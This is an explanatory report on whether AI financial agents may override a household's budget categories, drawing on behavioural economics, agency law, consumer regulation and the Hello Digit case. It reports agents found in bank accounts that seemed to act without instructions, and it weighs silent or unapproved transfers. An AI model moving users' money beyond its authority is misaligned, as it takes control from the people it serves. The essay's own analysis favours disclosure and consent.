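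Customers of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo keep $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest, equal to 16% of the three banks' liabilities. Albu reports that paying 3% on that money would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* (The Investor, 2026) cites a broader Financial Times estimate that American banks would lose $500 billion in value if all $20 trillion in their accounts went wherever it earned most. This would be a one-off loss to shareholders, unlike the annual $47 billion cost. The Investor, who writes for the British finance blog Monevator, thinks the estimate is probably too high because banks will fight back.

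Savers have moved idle money quickly before, once moving it became easy. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that by 2017 Chinese savers had shifted $268 billion into Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund built into a payment app. *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* points out that they had known about better rates for years but began to move their money when it took a single tap. Crosman (2026) reports a more sceptical view in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*: technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move deposits en masse any time soon.

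Mental accounting gives banks only limited protection against losing deposits, because a household that keeps a separate holiday fund can still move it to another bank. Some deposits will stay because money for this week's bills has to be close at hand, so an estimate that assumes every idle dollar can move is somewhat too high. The gain to each household may also shrink as more people move, because old banks would have to pay more to keep deposits and new ones could pay less to attract them.

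A sudden outflow would be more dangerous than a gradual one. Fintech Takes raises the possibility of agents with live data feeds moving deposits on their users' behalf. If many agents reacted to the same news within minutes, a bank could face withdrawals faster than it could raise cash. Like the second household facing its tax bill, the bank would have enough assets in total but too little cash that day.

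For now, four large firms' bans on outside agents limit this risk. On an October 13 earnings call, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, defended his bank's ban by citing the danger to customers and the bank (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents. According to Mills's sources, some of the agents that banks found inside customers' accounts seemed to be acting without instructions, and many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. Such a bank can't distinguish a transfer the user asked for from an override.

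Security is therefore a real reason for the ban, as well as a convenient one for banks that profit from idle deposits. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Some of the banks are preparing similar services of their own, and JPMorgan is building a sweep called Smart Cash (PYMNTS). Customers could use a bank's own tool without sharing a password, but it might not cover accounts at other banks, and the bank would have little incentive to send money to a competitor.

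An agent can provide most of the benefits of a virtual ledger without being able to move money. With read-only access, which most banks allow or are moving towards, it can keep the ledger, track due dates and tell the household what to transfer. The second household needs to move its three funds only once to start earning the extra $414 a year. The first household could set up its internal loan with one card payment and a monthly standing order.

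## When, if ever, is an agent justified in overriding a user's categories?

An agent's case for overriding a category is strongest when it only changes how the user reaches a goal, and weakest when it replaces the goal with one it considers better. In between, a lot depends on how good its evidence of a mistake is and whether the user can undo what it does. An agent that doesn't ask first has a fair case for moving a small sum to prevent an imminent overdraft, but almost none for emptying a holiday fund, even to save the user $540 a year.

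The wider dispute is about paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) sorts the participants into three camps. Coercive paternalists think findings about human error strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists think the findings justify "nudges", such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists deny that the findings support paternalism. They argue mostly about what governments should do, so we largely have to infer what each camp would let an AI agent do.

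### Changing the means or replacing the end

The example household has $80 left in its grocery budget and wants groceries that cost $120. Suppose the agent finds the same groceries elsewhere for $95. The household gets the food it wanted and goes $15 over budget instead of $40, so the agent has only found a better way to meet the household's goal. If the agent swaps the frozen pizza for lentils because it decides the family should eat better, it has replaced that goal with its own.

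In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) strongly criticise the idea that economists can correct people's choices, but they accept it in cases like the cheaper shop. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less. Moving a holiday fund from an account that pays no interest to one that pays 4% is a similar case, because the fund keeps its purpose.

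By contrast, a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats isn't correcting a mistake, because the child really does enjoy chocolate. The parent is acting on a different aim for the child.

Using the holiday fund to clear the card could be either kind of act. If the fund exists only to pay for a trip in July, clearing the card and refilling the fund by then changes the means. If the household keeps the fund because it would run the card up again, the agent has removed a restraint and put nothing in its place. And if the parents promised the money to their children, the agent has put lower interest above a promise. The bank balance is the same in all three cases, so the distinction is no use to an agent until it knows what the category is for. (How it could learn this from what people say and do is a separate problem.)

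### Is there a true preference beneath the mistake?

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose steering people towards what makes them better off "as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, a cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and any order affects what people take, so the director may as well choose one that helps them. An agent similarly has to choose how to present costs. It can describe the cost of the holiday fund as $540 a year, $45 a month or $1.48 a day, and the household may react differently to each.

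Thaler and Sunstein identify what people would judge better for themselves by asking what those people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Assuming complete self-control is a problem when the standard is applied to mental accounting. A perfectly disciplined version of the household would pay off the card today and keep it paid off, but the real household may need the fund because it lacks that discipline. The standard makes more sense if the agent asks what the ideal self would *advise the real one to do*, which might well be to leave the fund alone.

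Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection to this method, which they call "preference purification" because it tries to strip the errors out of people's choices and recover the preferences underneath. In their view, it assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and nobody has shown that such an agent exists. They imagine a man called Joe, whose choice of food depends on how prominently the cafeteria displays it. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the position of a cream cake would still affect him. It might, since wanting a cake because it is in front of you isn't an error of reasoning.

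In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong.

The holiday fund may have the same problem. Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want to empty the holiday fund to pay off your card?" Many households would say no. Then suppose the card is paid off and the fund is empty, and the agent asks, "Do you want to borrow $3,000 at 22% and put it in an account at 4%?" Many of the same households would presumably say no again, although the choice is still between having both the fund and the debt and having neither. Their answers would conflict, and more intelligence wouldn't settle how much they should mind losing the fund.

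Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification against the objection that it invents an inner agent. Beck separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, economists can ask which preferences would be coherent without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. This answers the objection, but an AI agent still can't use coherence alone to decide what to do, because the household could become coherent by paying off the card, by deciding that the fund is worth $540 a year, or by borrowing from the fund to pay down the card.

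The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel are more cautious. As Infante and colleagues explain, they would respect any preference that stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change. When choices conflict, they would set aside any that people made while something impaired their ability to take in information or act as they intended. If a conflict remains after that, the planner has to accept it. If the household refuses to pay off the card because it thinks the card is still interest-free, the agent can discount the refusal. But if the household understands the cost and its answer still depends on the wording, the agent has no grounds for preferring either answer.

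This approach leaves many cases undecided, and someone still has to decide which circumstances count as an impairment. In one experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. An agent might see a user approve a $60 takeaway at nine in the evening that they would have refused at breakfast. Tiredness may have distorted the choice, or the user may have had a long day and wanted the takeaway more than they could have predicted.

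One can also believe that people make mistakes and still doubt that others should correct them. Infante and colleagues criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification. Hausman endorses it for measuring people's welfare but has serious reservations about nudging as a policy.

### Does an agent know enough to correct anyone?

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners lack the knowledge that paternalism requires. They would need to know what people really want, how strong each bias is, how the biases interact, and what people already do to restrain themselves. The last two matter most here. A household may be too ready to spend on its card and also too reluctant to touch its savings. If an agent corrects only the reluctance, it removes what was limiting the overspending.

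The best reply is that an AI agent can know far more about one household than a government knows about millions. Sunstein has developed this idea in a series of papers on "choice engines", which use AI to help people choose. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues that these engines could save people money and time by correcting for the poor information and bias that lead them to impose costs on their future selves ("internalities"). Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) adds that AI could take account of costs to others, and might nudge or even require consumers to do so. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such engines can serve liberal values, since they can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting bias.

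The $540 would be an internality if the household were paying it by mistake, and personal data could help an agent find out. Three years of statements might show whether the household ran its card up again each time it cleared the balance, which would answer part of Rizzo and Whitman's challenge. But the statements wouldn't show that the parents had promised the children a holiday, or how much the promise mattered. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's *On Liberalism*, finds a tension in his position. Sunstein accepts that planners have limited knowledge and that people should be free to experiment with how they live, but he also wants a behavioural economics in which, on the reviewer's reading, the state works out what is good for them.

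Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies might use choice engines to exploit people's biases. They could exploit mental accounting as easily by respecting a user's categories as by overriding them. A bank that holds both the fund and the card debt collects the $540 difference in interest, so it would profit from an agent that never mentioned the debt. A lender that wanted to refinance the debt would profit if the agent brought it up often.

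Even an honest and accurate agent might do harm. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a response to *Liberal AI*, suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals have traditionally defended free choice on the grounds that people know their own situation best, and that argument weakens if a machine knows it better. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people may be overwhelmed by complex decisions without help, but may end up living by choices that someone else has framed if they accept it. Koralus wants AI to support people's own search for the truth instead. For the example household, that might mean asking what the fund is for and what would happen to the card once it was paid off, before recommending anything.

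### What would count as evidence of a mistake?

An agent has evidence of a mistake if the user believes something false, such as that an interest-free period is still running, or pays more for exactly the same thing. The agent doesn't have such evidence just because the user's choice costs more than its own. Most of the coholders in Batista's survey already knew about the cost, though, so ignorance of it seems to explain little coholding.

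People may also break a rule they accept. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard this as an error. Their laboratory sample had 224 people, according to the data published with the paper. Participants saw six rules of consistent choice, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". For each rule, they could let it choose for them or make the choice themselves. On average, about 85% let the rule choose.

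Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, and those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each rule beside the choices that broke it, and let them change either, both or neither. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, the study also included the opposite of each rule, such as "choose C over A". People accepted these only about 10% of the time.

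| What people did about the conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made changes that left a conflict | 3% | 11% |

When people's choice of gamble conflicted with a sensible rule and they resolved the conflict, they usually decided that the gamble was the mistake. This supports Thaler and Sunstein's claim that people often recognise their own errors on reflection. Infante and colleagues could object that the revised choice is just another choice made in another setting. Nielsen and Rehbeck answer that people had strictly more information when they revised, because they had seen the rule and their choices together.

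The same results are a reason not to enforce rules automatically. In half of the conflicts with sensible rules, people kept their original gambles, either by dropping the rule or by accepting the inconsistency. An agent that had silently applied the rule they endorsed would have gone against their final choice in each of these cases. People changed their gambles in 79% of conflicts with a rule about making the same choice twice, but in only 29% of conflicts with a rule about taking the gamble that offers better odds at every prize level.

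A less encouraging follow-up with 500 people online tested one of the more complex rules and its opposite. In both cases, people changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, so their agreement was no sign that the rule was good. A user who taps "yes" on a phone may not be thinking any more carefully than these participants were.

Nobody seems to have run this test on budget categories, and it would carry over only in part. In the laboratory, it was clear which was the rule and which was the choice, but the example household might endorse two rules that conflict. It might endorse "never pay 22% to keep money at 4%", which the holiday fund breaks, and also "holiday money is for holidays", which using the fund to clear the card would break. A fair test would show the household both rules and the cost of keeping each, and allow it to keep both.

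The gambles also involved no promises to children and no temptation. People needed no willpower after choosing a gamble, whereas a household that agrees on Sunday to pay off its credit card still has to resist using it on Friday. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a financial adviser could improve someone's saving by enforcing consistency, but leave the question open.

### How far an agent should go

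An agent can intervene at five levels.

| Level | Holiday fund and card | $40 gap in the grocery money |
|---|---|---|
| Report the cost | Say that keeping both costs about $540 a year | Say that the list is $40 over budget |
| Propose a change | Suggest lending part of the fund to the card, with a repayment schedule | Suggest a higher budget or a shorter list |
| Ask each time | Request approval for every transfer | Ask whether to take $40 from the restaurant budget |
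| Act reversibly and notify | Make the transfer, report it at once and offer to undo it | Buy the food, take the $40 and offer to put it back |
| Act silently | Clear the card and say nothing | Buy the food and say nothing |

Thaler and Sunstein could accept many of the ways an agent might override a user's categories. *It's all Cass Sunstein's default*, in strategy+business, reports that Sunstein thinks a nudge must be easy to decline. A proposal with the recommended button already highlighted would meet that condition. Acting first and then notifying the user might also meet it if the user could reverse the change with one tap, because this works like automatic enrolment. Acting silently would not, since people can't decline something they don't know about.

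However, an agent can't make an action reversible by offering to reverse it. It can move $40 between two budgets in a ledger and move it back, but it can't undo a grocery purchase after the family has eaten the food. If the agent pays $3,000 to the card, the household can get the cash back only by borrowing it as a cash advance, which usually carries a fee and starts charging interest immediately. So by Thaler and Sunstein's own principle, the agent should ask before it pays off the card.

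Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the level depends on the evidence. If the household wrongly thinks the card is interest-free, the agent may discount its refusal. But unlike a planner writing rules for a whole population, the agent can correct the belief and ask again, so it rarely needs to act on its own. Without evidence of a misunderstanding, it should follow the household's category.

Infante and colleagues write about measuring welfare and set no rules for agents. Still, if there is no hidden preference to appeal to, an agent can't justify an unapproved transfer by saying that the household "really" wanted it. The agent could instead report the cost, propose a change and carry out what the household approves. Rizzo and Whitman would probably have the agent propose a change only once. A proposal lets the household tell the agent what it doesn't know, such as what the fund is for,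 but an agent that keeps proposing the same change after a refusal is ignoring the household's answer.

Only coercive paternalists would have much reason to go further. Their best case is an agent that protects a category from its own user, such as when the user is draining the holiday fund to gamble and dismisses every warning. Even then, a user with other cards can get around the agent and may stop telling it anything.

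Asking the user each time has drawbacks, even if it seems like a safe compromise. Sunstein, in *Choosing not to choose*, argues that insisting on a decision from people who would rather delegate it can itself be paternalistic. People may also stop dealing with constant questions. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that gave participants more conflicts to review, they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that human approval can become a rubber stamp when people have too little time or information to challenge the machine. A user who is asked about every $3 overspend may approve a $3,000 transfer without checking it.

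### Overdrafts and permission in advance

Suppose the household's current account holds $120 and a $180 electricity payment is due at midnight. The bank charges $35 for an overdraft, and nobody answers the agent's messages. The agent could move $60 from the holiday fund, record the transfer as an internal loan and report it straight away.

John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, allowed an exception of this kind. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Likewise, few people want to pay a bank $35 for nothing. Thaler and Sunstein could accept the transfer because the household can reverse it on payday. Bernheim and Rangel could accept it because the household probably overlooked the bill. Infante and colleagues could treat it like the energy tariffs, because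 one option is plainly cheaper. To compare a $35 charge with no charge, an agent needs little of the knowledge that Rizzo and Whitman say planners lack.

The argument for overriding gets weaker as the sum grows, the deadline gets further away or the money has a more personal purpose. It wouldn't justify paying off the card, because waiting a day for an answer costs the household about $1.50. It also wouldn't justify borrowing from the education fund if the holiday fund could cover the bill. Some users would rather pay the $35 than let anyone touch the holiday fund, perhaps because they fear the first withdrawal will lead to others.

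An agent can avoid guessing by asking beforehand. When the household sets up the fund, the agent could ask whether it may borrow up to $100 from it to prevent an overdraft if it can't reach anyone. If the household agrees, the midnight transfer is no longer an override, because the agent is following the household's judgement. The permission should name the categories, the purpose and the maximum sum, and it should expire, since the household's reasons may change. The law may limit what the permission can cover.

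People can also use advance instructions to bind themselves. Suppose a user tells the agent in January to refuse any withdrawal from the holiday fund, then in March asks it for $400 for a concert. The agent must go against one of the two instructions. Obeying the later one would make the January instruction pointless, but refusing outright would make the agent as rigid as the Kenyan Lockbox. In January, the agent could instead offer a two-day wait for concert withdrawals and no wait for medical bills. The user would then have agreed to the delay before wanting the tickets.

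### How much control people want to give up

Survey evidence suggests that no single level of delegation would suit everyone. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do it all. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted the system to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing, compared with 21.1% and 10.4% for travel.

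One of the five finance tasks was categorising, creating and tracking budget adjustments, but fewer than 60 people on average saw each task, so the survey provides little evidence about budgets alone. It also had no question about whether an agent should go against a budget. The participants were keen users of AI, and over half used chatbots daily, so the general public might want to delegate less.

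Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but get approval before confirming them. The evidence for this preference is limited, though. People asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0% of the written answers across all nine areas, but explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. Some may have taken that right for granted, and the researchers asked for these answers only from people who wanted some automation.

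A smaller study separates advice from action more directly. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in the United States and Britain compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, then decide whether to use any of the advisers for new tasks. People rejected all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult an adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. They rejected all three in 27% of cases when it would draft messages, but those cases involved different situations. None of the tasks involved managing a household's money, though one was about donating to charity.

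The study also offers a hint about how an agent might disagree with its user. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40% of choices). The adviser that matched their values on both counts got 31%. This preference disappeared when people chose an adviser for the new tasks. People may welcome an agent that argues for paying off the card because the interest saved would buy a longer holiday, without wanting that agent to move the money. (Park and colleagues inferred what people favoured from a questionnaire about their values, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation all along.)

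Delegating a decision may be bad for people even when they want to do it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

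Sharma and colleagues define delegating a decision as disempowering if the resulting action conflicts with the person's values; delegation alone doesn't count. The action can be one that somebody else takes on the person's behalf. An agent that saved $540 by breaking a promise to the children would meet that definition, even though the household would be richer.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also say there is too little evidence to tell how often people let AI replace their own deliberation, and that almost nobody has studied how repeated delegation affects the ability to deliberate. But one of Sharma and colleagues' results bears directly on how developers might judge an override. In feedback that users chose to submit, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment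 received more approval than average. Users might similarly approve in May when an agent pays off the card, and realize only in July how much they had wanted the holiday.

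## What do the law and AI developers' own rules require?

A person hired to manage an American household's money would generally have to obey an instruction to leave the holiday fund alone, even if moving it would save the household $540 a year. No settled law places the same duty on an AI financial agent, which operates under a mixture of consumer protection law, contract terms, its developer's own rules and limits built into payment systems. Some money also carries legal restrictions that a user can't lift by instructing the agent.

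### What a human agent would owe

If the example household hires a bookkeeper and gives her access to its accounts, she legally becomes its agent, someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The household becomes her principal. The main rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which comes from a summary of American agency law. Courts often follow the summary, but it does not bind them.

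Four of her duties matter for budget categories:

- She must follow all of the household's lawful instructions about her work.
- She must stay within her authority, which covers what she reasonably believes the household wants, judging by what it has communicated to her.
- She must be as careful and competent as agents in her position normally are.
- She must be loyal, which means acting for the household's benefit and not using its money or her position for her own gain.

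A careful bookkeeper would notice that the household is paying 22% on a card while its savings earn 4%. But her duty of care governs how well she does the job and does not permit her to disobey. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that she also has to pass on information she gains while working for the household. So she should probably mention the $540 and then do as the household says.

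Loyalty matters if someone else pays her. Suppose a bank offers her $50 for every customer she brings in, and she wants to move the holiday fund there. She must first tell the household about the $50 and get its consent. That consent has to cover either this transfer or a type of transaction the household could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of her work. A general "do whatever you think best", given before she mentioned any fee, would not be enough.

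Agency law also makes an agent a weak commitment device. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, whatever they agreed. Even if the household had told the bookkeeper to refuse all withdrawals from the holiday fund, it could dismiss her and take the money. Someone who wants a stronger commitment device needs one that doesn't depend on their own agent, such as a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal.

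### Is a budget category an instruction?

If a household tells its bookkeeper, "Never spend more than $600 a month on groceries without asking," and she buys $120 of food without asking when only $80 is left, she has disobeyed an instruction. A spreadsheet line that reads "Groceries: $600" is harder to interpret because it could be a limit or a forecast. The legal question is then what she could reasonably believe the household wants.

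Desai and Riedl illustrate this kind of judgement with an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. A boss who had said "keep it under $100" would have good reason to complain.

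No court seems to have applied these rules to a household's mental accounting, but they suggest how much weight to give different kinds of categories.

| What the agent knows | Likely status | What it should do about the $40 grocery gap |
|---|---|---|
| The user said never to exceed $600 without asking | An instruction | Stop at $80 or ask |
| The user's budget lists $600 for groceries | Evidence of what the user wants, but ambiguous | Ask, and record whether the figure is a ceiling |
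| The agent proposed $600 and the user accepted it with one tap | An instruction if the agent presented it as a limit | Stop or ask, and check that the user meant it |
| The user usually spends about $600 | A habit | Buy the food if the user asked for it, and mention that spending is higher than usual |

A habit can still affect what an agent may do. Some of the Australian bank customers described earlier used one card almost exclusively for one type of purchase. If such a customer asks an agent to buy groceries without naming a card, the agent can reasonably assume that they want the usual one. It would have less justification for choosing another card for the cashback. But if the customer names a different card, that instruction overrides the habit.

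Changed circumstances can end an agent's authority, but they don't extend it. Under the Restatement, authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the household authorised $300 a month to repay an internal loan and then someone lost their job, the bookkeeper should check before making the next payment. Higher food prices, by contrast, might be a good reason to suggest a bigger grocery budget, but they don't entitle her to raise a $600 limit herself.

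Two people can also appoint the same agent. If both parents told the bookkeeper to protect an education fund, she would be unwise to let just one of them release it.

### Best interests and good outcomes

Other rules focus more on the client's welfare. American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the act, said in 2019 that this duty includes giving advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. Stockbrokers have a related duty when they recommend investments to ordinary customers.

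These duties wouldn't let an adviser ignore a client's categories. A client who wants separate portfolios for retirement and education has told the adviser something about their objectives. The adviser may argue that separate portfolios are inefficient, but still needs authority to combine them. The duties concern investments, so they mostly don't cover grocery budgets or which card to use, but they could apply if an adviser recommended selling shares to pay off a credit card.

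The UK's Consumer Duty covers more of everyday finance. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Among other things, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Freshfields adds that applying the duty to AI agents that buy things raises several unanswered questions.

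A British bank might therefore struggle to defend an agent that tracked a customer's idle savings and expensive debt for years without ever mentioning the cost of holding both. The fact that the customer had labelled the money would be a poor excuse if they didn't know that cost. A clear warning would probably do much to meet the duty. The duty is much less likely to justify an unapproved transfer, because British payment rules separately require the payer's consent.

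These rules give an agent stronger reasons to tell users when their mental accounting costs them money than to override it. But the rules apply to regulated firms, and a general AI company may not be covered.

### What changes when the agent is software

The bookkeeper's duties don't transfer automatically to an AI agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that under the Restatement a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be a principal or an agent. The commentary limits this view to programs available "at present", and Powell argues that courts should recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law, since these systems can respond to events that nobody planned for.

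Desai and Riedl argue against treating software as a legal agent, because a program can't consent to the relationship and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it the way it would deter a bookkeeper. They propose using agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then finding technical ways to do both. A developer following this approach would build an agent to obey lawful instructions and stay within its authority, even though no court could hold the software itself to those duties.

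The company behind the agent is a legal person and could owe duties to the user. But Desai and Riedl point out that companies will often offer AI agents under terms of service that disclaim any guarantee that the agents will work perfectly. A user who assumes the company has the same duties as a human money manager may find that it has promised much less.

Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Courts still have to decide when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

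An agent might spend $120 on groceries when the household has only $80 left in its budget, which the shop can't see. With a human agent, the shop could generally hold the household to the purchase if the household's own conduct, such as handing over its card, made the agent's authority look genuine. If courts treat software similarly, a private spending limit will constrain the agent but won't let the household get out of the sale. The household would have to complain to the agent's provider.

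A user may not be able to get money back from the bank after an agent's mistake either. Two federal laws limit what American consumers lose from unauthorised card charges and electronic transfers. But Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Next Wave Arrives* that these protections generally exclude transactions by someone the consumer has authorised to use the card. Many people they interviewed in the industry wanted to treat an AI agent's mistake like a human agent's. The shop and the payment company would then not have to cover the loss, and the user and the agent's provider would have to settle who does.

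Suppose an agent with permission to make payments uses the holiday fund to pay off the household's credit card. The household gave the agent access but never approved that transfer. It is unsettled whether the transfer would be legally "unauthorised", and the answer could determine who has to pay for an override.

Baker McKenzie reports that a California law enacted in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their actions didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it.

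A user's permission may also not be enough to let an agent into someone else's website. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that had entered password-protected parts of its site through customers' accounts. A judge barred this access while the case went on, and rejected the argument that the agent automatically inherited the customers' right of access. By June 2026 that order was on hold pending an appeal. The outcome could affect the dispute between banks and outside agents.

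The industry has begun to propose its own rules. FDATA (2026), a trade association for financial technology companies, divides agents' activities into reading data, giving instructions and making transactions. It wants duties of loyalty, care and disclosure to grow with the agent's discretion. An agent told to "look after my savings" would have much stronger duties than one told to move $500 on the first of every month. FDATA also wants to let users give standing authorisations, so its members would take on duties but also benefit from greater access.

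In Britain, the sender's and recipient's payment firms already split equally the cost of refunding victims of certain scams, up to £85,000. Freshfields warns that payment firms could face large losses if regulators took a similar approach to AI agents.

### Money that the law keeps apart

Most categories are only as binding as the user wants them to be, but some divisions exist in law. An agent that treats the following as part of one household pool could break the law or help its user do so:

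- money in a trust, which the trustee must use according to the trust's terms and for its beneficiaries;
- a custodial account, where an adult manages money that already belongs to a child;
- Social Security benefits that one person receives and manages for another;
- money that someone handles for an elderly parent under a power of attorney;
- client money held by a lawyer, or tenants' deposits that a landlord must keep separate under many states' laws.

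A virtual ledger isn't always enough for such money. Trustees generally have to keep trust property physically or legally separate from their own, and Desai and Riedl describe a similar duty for agents. Moving a child's money into the family's high-yield account could therefore be a breach even if the ledger recorded every cent correctly.

In other accounts the money belongs to the user, but taking it out early for the wrong purpose triggers tax. The table shows roughly what it would cost an American to withdraw enough to pay off the example household's $3,000 card debt. It assumes a 12% income tax rate and that one-fifth of the college plan is investment growth, and it ignores state taxes and exceptions.

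| Account | Federal tax on an early or non-qualifying withdrawal | Cost of getting $3,000 out |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional individual retirement account | Income tax plus 10% | $846 |
| Health savings account | Income tax plus 20% | $1,412 |
| College savings plan (a "529") | Income tax plus 10%, on the growth only | $138 |

The card costs $660 a year in interest. An agent that compared only interest rates might pay it off from the retirement account, which would cost the household $846 immediately, plus any future growth on the money. Withdrawing from the college plan looks cheaper than keeping the card debt, so an agent focused on efficiency might do that even after accounting for tax.

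That choice would usually be legal, because the parent who opens a 529 plan normally controls it. If the parent had put the money into a custodial account instead, it would belong to the child, and using it to pay off the parent's card would be misuse. Either account could appear in an app as "Emma's college", so an agent needs to know an account's legal type before it counts the balance as available.

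### Hello Digit and the promise of no overdrafts

The closest thing to a precedent for an AI financial agent is Hello Digit, a savings app that charged $5 a month to help people put money aside for holidays or emergencies. Its algorithm analyzed each customer's current account, calculated how much they could spare, and moved that amount into an account held in the company's name for the customer's benefit.

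According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Hello Digit told customers that it "never transfers more than you can afford". It also offered a "no overdraft guarantee" and promised to reimburse anyone who was overdrawn anyway. But its transfers routinely caused overdrafts, and it received complaints about them daily. It received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests from 2017 onwards and often refused them. It also kept a significant part of the interest on customers' savings, after saying it wouldn't.

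The CFPB's August 10, 2022 order, *Hello Digit, LLC*, required the company to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused, plus a $2.7 million penalty, about 40 times as much.

Hello Digit's mistake was to move money that customers needed for bills into savings, which is almost the reverse of emptying a holiday fund to pay a debt.

The CFPB found only that Hello Digit had deceived its customers about overdrafts, reimbursements and interest, not that companies have a general duty to respect people's categories. But if a company advertises that its agent "never touches your rent money", a regulator could check whether the agent keeps that promise. The precedent would pose less risk to a company that makes no promises about categories.

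The interest would have been a problem for a human agent too, since an agent may not profit from the principal's money without proper consent. Quick and colleagues describe a subtler conflict of interest in some personal finance apps. Critics say these apps recommend cash advances when a customer's balance falls, even when borrowing would leave the customer worse off. An app could do this while still displaying every budget category accurately.

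### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules are general, so applying them to a holiday fund takes some inference. Users can't normally enforce them in court.

The late-2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. The model should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, but respect the user's final decision. When it works on its own, it should keep to an agreed scope that includes which costs and side effects are acceptable. A $600 grocery limit would naturally be part of that scope.

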